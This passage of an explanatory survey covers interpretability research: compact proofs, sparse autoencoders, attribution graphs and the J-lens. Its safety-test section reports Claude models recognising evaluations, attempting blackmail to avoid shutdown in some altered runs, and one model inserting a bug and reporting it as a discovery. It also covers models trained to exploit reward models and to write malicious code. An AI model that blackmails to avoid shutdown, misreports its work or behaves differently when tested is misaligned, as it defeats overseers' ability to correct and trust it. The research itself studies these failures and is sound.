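The result counts against the strong form of universality in "Zoom In", since even addition has several learned solutions. It counts much less against readability, because people can follow the Pizza algorithm once someone has worked it out. In practice, though, an explanation of one network may be false of a very similar one. The two networks both represent their input as circles, so comparing only those representations could miss the difference. There may still be a common description at a higher level, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract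 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method for estimating whether two models have equivalent interpretations, with mathematical conditions based on how similar their representations are.

### Proofs that are shorter than checking every input

A computer can run the modular addition network on all 12,769 pairs, so nobody needs a compact proof of its accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network leads to shorter proofs when there are far more inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights, and the networks differed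 only in their random starting point. The 16.8 million possible inputs were few enough to check them all for comparison, and the networks were right on 99.92 percent of them on average.

In these networks, raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the attention head copies whatever it attends to. Suppose the input contains one 50 and three 49s. The 50 gets 1/(1 + 3/3.4), or 53 percent, of the attention, so the head copies it more strongly than 49. Smaller numbers in place of the 49s would receive less attention, so this one calculation covers all 500,000 inputs in which a single 50 is the largest number.

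That calculation assumes that position has no effect and that copying is perfect. A proof has to allow for the ways in which a real network departs from the tidy account. Gross and colleagues wrote programs that take a network's weights and calculate a number b, along with mathematical arguments that, for any network of this design,

b ≤ true accuracy

These proofs assume that the unexplained parts of a network take whatever values would most harm the network's accuracy, whereas ordinary ablation replaces those parts with zero or an average value. If the network still gets an input right with these worst-case values, the unexplained parts can't make it fail on that input.

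The researchers created 102 proof strategies, which make different trade-offs between length and precision. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it needs.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat the smaller numbers as a group and assume the worst about them | 2 million | 70.2% |
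| Also replace some of the weights with simple patterns | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. As the proofs get shorter still, the guarantee weakens quickly. It also depends heavily on the details of the method. For some components, the third strategy assumes the worst case only for how far they depart from their average. Otherwise it would guarantee just 35 percent.

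The saving in computation is much larger for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers, a task with about 10³⁶ possible inputs. Checking them all would take around 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The second strategy proved in under two minutes that the average accuracy was at least 88.4 percent. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5 percent.

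A guarantee like this also tests an explanation more strictly than the correlation scores that researchers use to judge descriptions of neurons, because it has to hold even for rare inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations obtained by any other method. Gross and colleagues found some support for this use. Among proofs of equal length, the bound was generally better for networks that fitted the simple account of attention more closely, but even in the clearest case, closeness of fit explained only 41 percent of the variation in the bounds.

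### Why the leftovers are a problem

The main obstacle to a proof is the part of a network with no visible pattern. In these networks, attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each table, leaving what looked like noise. In one network, this noise could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one changes its score by about 7 in the same units, so the noise is harmless.

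However, the researchers found this out by multiplying the four tables, which takes too much computation for a short proof. A standard bound based on the size of each table separately allows for a change of 43. With that bound, the proof could rely on the network to distinguish only numbers that are more than six apart. A bound that takes less computation allows for a change of 2,732. It is useless here because the numbers would have to be about 390 apart, and they only range from 0 to 63. A more careful method reduced the figure to 5.7, but the researchers had to design it for this purpose.

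The errors would be as large as the easily computed bounds allow only if they combined in the worst possible way. They don't, but nobody has a short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no such explanation exists that people could follow. A network with dozens of layers multiplies many more tables, so the gap between the actual error and the provable bound could grow very quickly.

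The largest network that Gross and colleagues studied finds the largest of ten numbers below 128. If it is as wide as their main network, it has about 12,600 weights. The smallest language model that Gurnee and colleagues probed for features is more than 5,000 times larger. Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to a network with an MLP trained on modular addition. "Evaluating Explanations" cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Nobody appears to have proved a useful bound in this way for a general-purpose language model. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale, and they think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can scale.

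Other researchers are trying to prove the narrower claim that a circuit behaves like the full model. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), most methods for finding circuits don't guarantee this, and even small changes to the input can break the match. The paper uses tools from neural network verification to find circuits that provably match the model across a continuous range of inputs, such as all slightly altered versions of one image. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside that range.

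### Explanations for computers to read

The Alignment Research Center, a research group that helped to fund the compact proofs project, has concluded that proof is too strict a standard. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes "heuristic explanations", which support an estimate rather than a guarantee. Suppose that 100 small errors each push a result up or down by 1. A proof has to allow for a total error of 100. If the errors are unrelated, their total will typically be about √100, or 10. A heuristic estimate could use 10 until someone finds a connection between the errors. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher, drafted a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number.

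The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect people to read these explanations. Its *Competing with sampling* predicts that most networks contain structure far too complex for a person to understand fully. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, but an algorithm would use it to estimate, for example, how often the network will do something catastrophic. A test on a million random inputs has only a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure that occurs on one input in a billion, and an estimate based on the network's structure might do better.

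This is a coherent way to accept that networks have structure while giving up on people being able to read it. But it is less safe, because an estimate that treats errors as unrelated will be wrong when they are connected, and a rare dangerous behaviour could depend on such a connection.

The work is also at an early stage. A talk, *Low probability estimation*, reports that methods which look inside a network beat naive sampling. The team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. Its central conjecture is that anything that can be estimated by random sampling can be estimated at least as well from the network's structure. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's new executive director calls the wider plan "an ambitious bet". The plan is to find explanations of networks and use them to detect and correct misalignment.

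### Turning a network into a program

A proof is much easier to write about ordinary code than about weights. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the step from one to the other for recurrent networks. Such a network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a set of numbers, called the hidden state, as its memory. At each step it calculates

new state = f(old state, next item)

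output = g(new state)

The MIPS system searches for the smallest network that makes no mistakes on test data. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, then looks for clusters among the hidden states and interprets them as bits or whole numbers. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that describe how one state leads to the next and writes them out as a Python program.

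For the addition of binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of an output digit and a carried digit. The program that MIPS extracted amounts to

output digit = carried digit XOR first digit XOR second digit

new carried digit = 1 if at least two of those three digits are 1, and 0 otherwise

This is ordinary column addition in base two. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program writes 0 and carries 1, writes 0 and carries 1 again, then writes 1. The result is 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool called Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones not in the test data.

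However, the proof applies only to the program. The network agreed with the program on the test data but might still be wrong on an untested list, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead of the network.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when it had three attempts to write a program from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, leaving 19 that neither solved. The test favoured MIPS because the researchers had already excluded every task that their networks failed to learn. Even so, MIPS failed to extract programs for tracking the largest number so far and for running addition with any modulus from 4 to 8, though it succeeded with a modulus of 3. Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to noisy hidden states, which corrupt a few entries in the table that the formulas have to match, and to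 networks that store information as continuous quantities.

Converting weights into code makes them easier to verify, but the code can still be hard to read. In one task, the network had to add up the last five numbers it had seen. Without the rewriting step, MIPS produced a program with lines such as "−b + c + 190", while with it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

### Provably safe AI and its critics

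Max Tegmark, who worked on MIPS, hopes to use such methods at a much larger scale. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which he wrote with Steve Omohundro, proposes that developers build advanced AI systems that provably meet requirements set by people. One way is to extract what a network has learned and verify it, as with the binary adder. Another is to leave the network unreadable and accept its recommended actions only if it supplies a proof that they are safe. The system's intelligence wouldn't help it cheat, since no system can prove a mathematical falsehood. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, as with the machine-checked mathematical proofs that language models now write.

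The second approach would make the readability of networks much less important. It needs a mathematical model of how actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a way to check the proof that a system meets that statement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, including Tegmark and Omohundro, develops a family of such approaches. They argue that AI systems may soon be as critical to safety as infrastructure that already has to meet high standards, so developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability. They also think systems with guarantees could remain competitive with systems that lack them.

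Critics reply that the hard part is specifying what to prove. In all the proofs above, the researchers could state the right answer in one line, such as "output the largest number", but nobody can do this for "treat people safely". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove that a realistic system would keep to such a goal. He adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Another critic points out that finding the computation behind an answer doesn't settle whether the answer was honest or manipulative.

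One reply is that a specification doesn't have to describe everything people value. The critic who raised manipulation accepts that developers can specify narrower properties, such as whether a system read data it had no right to see or took an irreversible step without asking. Tegmark also argues that an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so developers could place precise limits on actions. He believes people can model physical, digital and social systems exactly enough to do this.

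For software, this seems right. A developer can state exactly which files a program may open, and engineers have verified some large ordinary programs, though very few. For social systems, Tegmark's claim seems far too strong. Every message in a fraud might obey all the rules about individual messages, and a rule against the fraud as a whole would need a definition of deception that nobody has. Developers also tend to use neural networks for tasks they can't specify. If they could write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a dog, they would have little reason to train a network to recognise one.

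## 2023–2026: How much of a large language model can be read

Most people who study large language models try to read parts of them rather than prove anything about the whole. From 2023 to early 2025, their main tool was the sparse autoencoder.

### A dictionary for activations

The method became well known through *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team had first tried to prevent superposition by training models that could use very few neurons at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings each.

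Training can give a neuron two meanings even without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first kind, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to lower the loss therefore produces the neuron that fires for two kinds.

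So the team left the model alone and trained a second network to take its activations apart. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activations, x, for every token.
2. Calculate how active each feature in the dictionary is, using that feature's own weights wᵢ and bias cᵢ:

   fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

3. Rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, which have length 1:

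   x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

4. Adjust all the weights, directions and biases to minimise

   L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term of L is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each token with only a few features. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, λ is 0.1, b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly by using the first two features at strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. It can also rebuild them exactly by using only the third feature at a strength of 5, for a penalty of 0.5, so training favours this option. Lowering that strength to 4.95 reduces the total loss slightly further, to 0.4975, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Researchers call this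 bias towards weak activations shrinkage.

Once the dictionary is trained, people or language models read the text on which each feature fires and try to name the feature. The loss does not reward features for making sense to people.

The first model had a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One feature in that dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 percent of those that activate it strongly. The most similar neuron fires on a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The researchers also found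 a closely matching feature (correlation 0.91) in a second model trained from a different random start.

The team picked that feature partly because it is easy to check. To judge typical features, one author rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw text from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest examples. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that he couldn't guess at a meaning for a typical neuron. One rater with a stake in the result is weak evidence, but Claude also predicted the features' activations significantly better than the neurons'.

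### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a model in commercial use, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

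Many of the features were much more abstract than "Arabic script". One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek and Russian, and on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Another fires on mistakes in code, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. A third fires on functions that add numbers, including a function that only calls another function that adds.

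The researchers tested these readings by steering, or fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its natural maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the code-error feature turned up, Claude reported an error in a correct program. When they turned up the addition feature and asked about a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

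Steering shows that a direction can push the output in the expected way. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because it sets the feature to five or ten times its natural maximum, far outside the range that the rest of the model has adapted to. Switching a feature off is a better test of its ordinary role. For the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the researchers switched off each active feature in turn to see which ones made "sad" a likelier ending than "happy". A feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness had the largest effects.

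The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. A concept's chance of having its own feature depended on how often the concept appears in text. They estimated that finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion working features. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than it took to train the model.

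It isn't obvious what "every feature" would mean, though. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries may pick out finer concepts, or their size may determine how finely they divide a continuous region. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description.

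### What the reconstruction loses

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model. They dropped the activity penalty, which makes feature activations too small, and kept only the k most active features for each token. This also lets researchers set the sparsity directly. Only 7 percent of the features never fired.

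Researchers also asked how much capability a model loses when the reconstruction replaces its real activations. They usually compare the resulting increase in the model's loss with the increase caused by setting the activations to zero. On that measure, the GPT-4 dictionary recovers 98.2 percent. Almost any reconstruction scores well this way, because setting the residual stream to zero wrecks the model. If doing so raised the loss from 2 to 12, for example, a dictionary that recovered 98.2 percent would still leave a loss of 2.18.

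Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the dictionary's effect by how much computing it would take to train an ordinary model with the same loss. Passing one layer of GPT-4 through the dictionary raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent as much computing.

| Model | Part studied | Largest dictionary | What the reconstruction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | its only MLP layer | 131,072 features | 94.5% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss |
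| Claude 3 Sonnet | residual stream, halfway | 34 million features | at least 65% of the variance in activations |
| GPT-4 | residual stream, five sixths of the way | 16 million features | a loss equal to 10% of the training compute |

The rows use different measures, so they can't show how quality changes with model size. Gao and colleagues tested this within the GPT-4 family and found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. This may be because larger models have learned more, not because they are less orderly. Either way, a complete dictionary takes more compute to build for a stronger model.

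A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well without being readable. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, yet have no structure. They described a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, as "not yet adequately monosemantic". They hoped that better training and larger dictionaries would help.

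### Why confidence fell

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found a lot of structure in the error that remains after a dictionary reconstructs a model's activations. A linear formula applied to the original activations predicts about half of the error itself and more than 90 percent of its size. Larger dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. If the errors came only from rare features that a small dictionary had no room for, we might expect a larger dictionary to reconstruct many of those passages well. Some of what the model computes may therefore not take the form of a few active directions, in which case no dictionary of this kind would capture it.

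Another result cast doubt on the readability scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on untrained transformers with random weights. The resulting features got automated explanation scores similar to those of features from trained models. This is possible because the input text already has structure. A random network still gives the word "nature" a distinctive activation, and a feature that fires on "nature" is easy to describe.

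Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling the weights of their small model. They also found many features for single words in the shuffled model, but they couldn't make sense of most of the others, and concluded that training creates a richer structure. The two findings are compatible. A high score shows that a feature has a simple description, but further tests are needed to tell whether the feature reflects something the model learned. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passes such tests because it responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. An average score over thousands of features doesn't show how many of them would pass.

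The most influential setback came from a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector hadn't seen in training. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind compared detectors built from dictionary features with a linear probe trained directly on the activations. The probe did almost perfectly. A detector using a single feature was too crude, and one combining about twenty features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on new kinds of request. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

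A probe has an advantage here because it can use everything in the activations, including what the dictionary loses, but it needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Templeton and colleagues had compared the methods using only a handful of examples, and found the dictionary features easier to interpret and usually better for steering. A dictionary can also reveal features that nobody thought to look for. So the DeepMind result is strong evidence against using dictionaries to detect a known problem, but much weaker evidence against using them to find unknown ones.

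### Tracing a single answer

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published two papers on a method for tracing these steps, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues). They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs, also using a few features at a time.

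The researchers then run the model on one prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. This makes the direct effect of one feature on a later one equal to the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these contributions as arrows, with the weakest removed.

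For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these two groups of features activate others that raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly reasons in two steps and partly relies on an association. To check the two-step route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", which it shouldn't do if it had only memorised the phrase about Dallas.

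The team estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. They also contain error terms for whatever the transcoder missed. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph of a prompt only tens of words long, so reading a long answer this way would be impractical without automation.

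### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers started from the words in the model's vocabulary, rather than searching for every feature and then naming it. For each word, they looked for the direction inside the model that makes the model more likely to output that word, either immediately or later.

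Their tool is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Let h be the residual stream at some layer and token, and h′ the residual stream in the final layer at the same token or a later one. The researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

over 1,000 passages of text. Each entry of the table J gives the typical effect of a small change. If raising one number in h by 0.01 usually raises a number in h′ by 0.02, that entry is 2. Multiplying the current h by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the reading. Averaging over many passages matters because it picks out what a direction usually leads the model to say, rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

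For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds the word "spider" in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap redirected the answer on 70 percent of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For a calculation such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens finds 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

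The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the animal swap worked only because the spider direction already contains some of the number 8. The animal swap took effect earlier in the model than the answer swap, which suggests that the model first computes the animal and then uses it to find the number.

The researchers define the "J-space" as everything that a few of the word directions, usually no more than 25, can describe together. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations at any layer, beyond what random directions would explain, yet most of the reasoning they tested seems to depend on it. In one experiment, they built a representation of the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answers to 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest, which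 held most of the variance, changed 28 percent, and only 6 percent when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many separate processes. The researchers claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The theory predicts that routine processing can bypass the workspace, which they tested with passages in Spanish. When they swapped Spanish for French inside the model, its answers to questions about the passage changed, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the famous author. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

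They found the same division when they removed the ten strongest word directions at each token across a band of layers. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it nearly always failed the two-step questions when the band was wide. It also got worse at translating and summarising. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because it then had less to keep track of internally.

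Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, responded at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They questioned the team before the report was final, and it changed partly in response to them. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that Anthropic's work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Readability depends on whether words like "spider" play the role they appear to play, and the swaps are good evidence that they often do.

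The researchers say the lens captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely. It can find only concepts that the vocabulary expresses in a single token, though the researchers have extended versions for phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Swaps worked well for countries but poorly for small numbers, either because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

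It also shows less of the mechanism than an attribution graph does. Someone who sees "spider" and then "8" knows which steps the model took, but not how it arrived at "spider".

### Reading models during safety tests

The researchers also used the lens on safety tests, where a model's behaviour can be misleading. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email, and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model writes anything, the lens picks up "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also picks up "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model has recognised the scenario as a test.

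To see whether this recognition affected what the model did, the researchers removed a list of such words from its workspace. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the change and in 13 after it. In most of the altered runs it still refused, often saying that blackmail is wrong. So its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test, but the ordinary test still underestimated the risk, and reading the model's answers in that test would not have revealed this.

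Some of the other examples come from Anthropic's checks on new models. The system card for Opus 4.5, a report on the model's tests published at its release, describes a case in which the model ignored fabricated search results without comment. The lens shows "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at that point, so the model had apparently recognised a trick. In the audit before the release of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a real bug in a program and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens shows "panic" as the model changes course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model has written anything about deception.

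These readings still need interpretation. "Fake" refers to the whole scenario in the first case, the search results in the second, and the model's own plan in the third. A researcher can only tell which by reading the surrounding text. "Panic" might mean that something in the model works like panic, or only that the situation resembles stories in which people panic. To use the lens as an alarm, a developer would need to know how often such words appear in harmless conversations.

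In two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, the lens revealed more than a casual look at the output. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the prejudices of the system that scores it, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. The team also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" now appeared in its workspace, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the words influence behaviour and don't just accompany it.

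However, the researchers warn that bad behaviour need not pass through the workspace. A model can continue a Spanish text without using the word "Spanish" there, and misbehaviour might also become automatic with enough practice. The lens would then miss it. This is a problem because developers most want to find misbehaviour that training has reinforced many times.

### What share has been read

Nobody has measured how much of a frontier model's computation people can read. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those rough figures, the company would have found about 3 percent at most, or nearer 1 percent counting only the 12 million features that fired.

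This is a guess about the number of concepts, and understanding a concept doesn't mean understanding every computation that uses it. The other figures have similar problems. The J-space's 10 percent share of variance understates its importance for reasoning, and the figure of a quarter for attribution graphs is a share of prompts that the researchers chose. But all these estimates come from people who built the tools, which makes it easier to believe that the readable share is small.

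### The argument over reliability

Amodei wants interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and compares the goal to an MRI scan. His main reason is that behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a model is deceptive, since a deceptive model would tend to behave well when people are watching. He thinks it would be unacceptable to deploy extremely powerful systems without knowing how they work. He also cites an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault and several other teams tried to find it. Some succeeded with the help of interpretability tools. He thinks interpretability is in a race with growing capabilities, so companies should invest more in it now.

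Neel Nanda replied to this kind of hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), a post he wrote in a personal capacity. He thinks interpretability is useful but can't provide high confidence that a model is safe. Every current method leaves part of the model unexplained, and deception could be in that part. Finding a suspicious representation is also much easier than showing that none exists. He thinks behavioural tests are unreliable too, for much the same reason that Amodei gives. He recommends combining several imperfect methods so that a model has to get past all of them.

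Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. Interpretability could detect most problems and still miss some, and Nanda accepts that it could help to catch more. The 2026 safety tests fit this middle position quite well. Researchers found that a model recognised a test and that this recognition affected its behaviour, which supports Amodei, but if they had found no problem, they couldn't have concluded that the model was safe. Nanda is probably right about the current tools, at least if "reliably" means well enough to base a high-stakes decision on a negative result.

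Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a broader attack in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They argue that after more than a decade of effort, one promising technique after another has disappointed, and they cite DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders as a recent case. They also think the aim is mistaken, because a large model, like the weather, is a complex system whose behaviour comes from a huge number of small interactions. They doubt that anyone could compress such a large system into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather work from the top down, finding the overall patterns of activity that go with properties such as honesty and learning to control those patterns.

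The 2026 swaps weaken the argument from the record, because they change a model's reasoning in ways the researchers predicted. But the J-lens only partly vindicates the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise. It works with patterns across a whole layer instead of reconstructing the model neuron by neuron, which is fairly close to what they recommend. Their point about compression seems right for a complete explanation of a model, but it is less convincing for a narrower question, such as why Claude answered "Austin" to a prompt about Dallas, because most of the model's knowledge is irrelevant to that answer.

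Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's dictionary, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that fully understanding how networks work is still worth pursuing. He says researchers can measure progress by testing whether the circuits they find are small and actually perform the task. Part of his evidence comes from models trained with nearly all their connections set to zero, which makes their circuits much easier to separate.

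## 2025–2026: Training a model to be readable, and what it costs

Most of the methods so far look for readable parts in a model trained only to predict well. Developers can also change the training so that readable parts are more likely to form. They can then measure how much this raises the loss of a model of the same size, or how much extra computing it takes to reach the same loss.

### Concept bottlenecks and a new activation function

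Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimate properties that people have named, then calculate their answer as a weighted sum of those estimates. A bird classifier might estimate 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "long bill". If a species has weights of 2 and −1 for these properties, its score is 1.6, and anyone can see where the score came from.

Training this way takes extra human work, because someone has to label the training examples with the properties as well as the answers. A fixed list of properties also leaves a lot out, and the network may encode the missing information in the properties it has. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" property that also carries hidden information about gender. The label would then be incomplete, even though the weighted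 sum would still be correct.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make the neurons of a language model clearer without naming anything in advance. They changed the activation function to the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. Each neuron's value is then multiplied by its share. If two neurons have values of 4 and 0, they output 3.93 and 0, but if both have a value of 4, they output only 2 each. Spreading a feature over many neurons therefore weakens it.

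SoLU raised the share of neurons that people could readily interpret from 35 to 60 percent, and the model predicted text about as well as before. But this performance depended on an extra step that rescales the layer's output, which can make small activations large again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU made some features clearer by hiding others, which would then be even harder to read. So the share of clear neurons can rise while part of the computation becomes harder to read. The same risk applies to later design changes, such as those that made a vision model clearer in Cammarata's October 2026 essay.

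### Removing nearly all the connections

The sparse models that Leo Gao cites in his defence of interpretability come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI team reasoned that a neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many overlapping features, because it can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

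The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The procedure also sets three quarters of the activations to zero in most places in the network.

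One table stays dense, with about 4.2 million entries, one for each pair of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. Each entry records how likely one token is to follow the other. People can read the table directly, and the sparse weights don't have to store the same facts.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Their method attaches an on-off switch to every node, meaning each neuron, each attention channel, and each place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training text. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, to minimise

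task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

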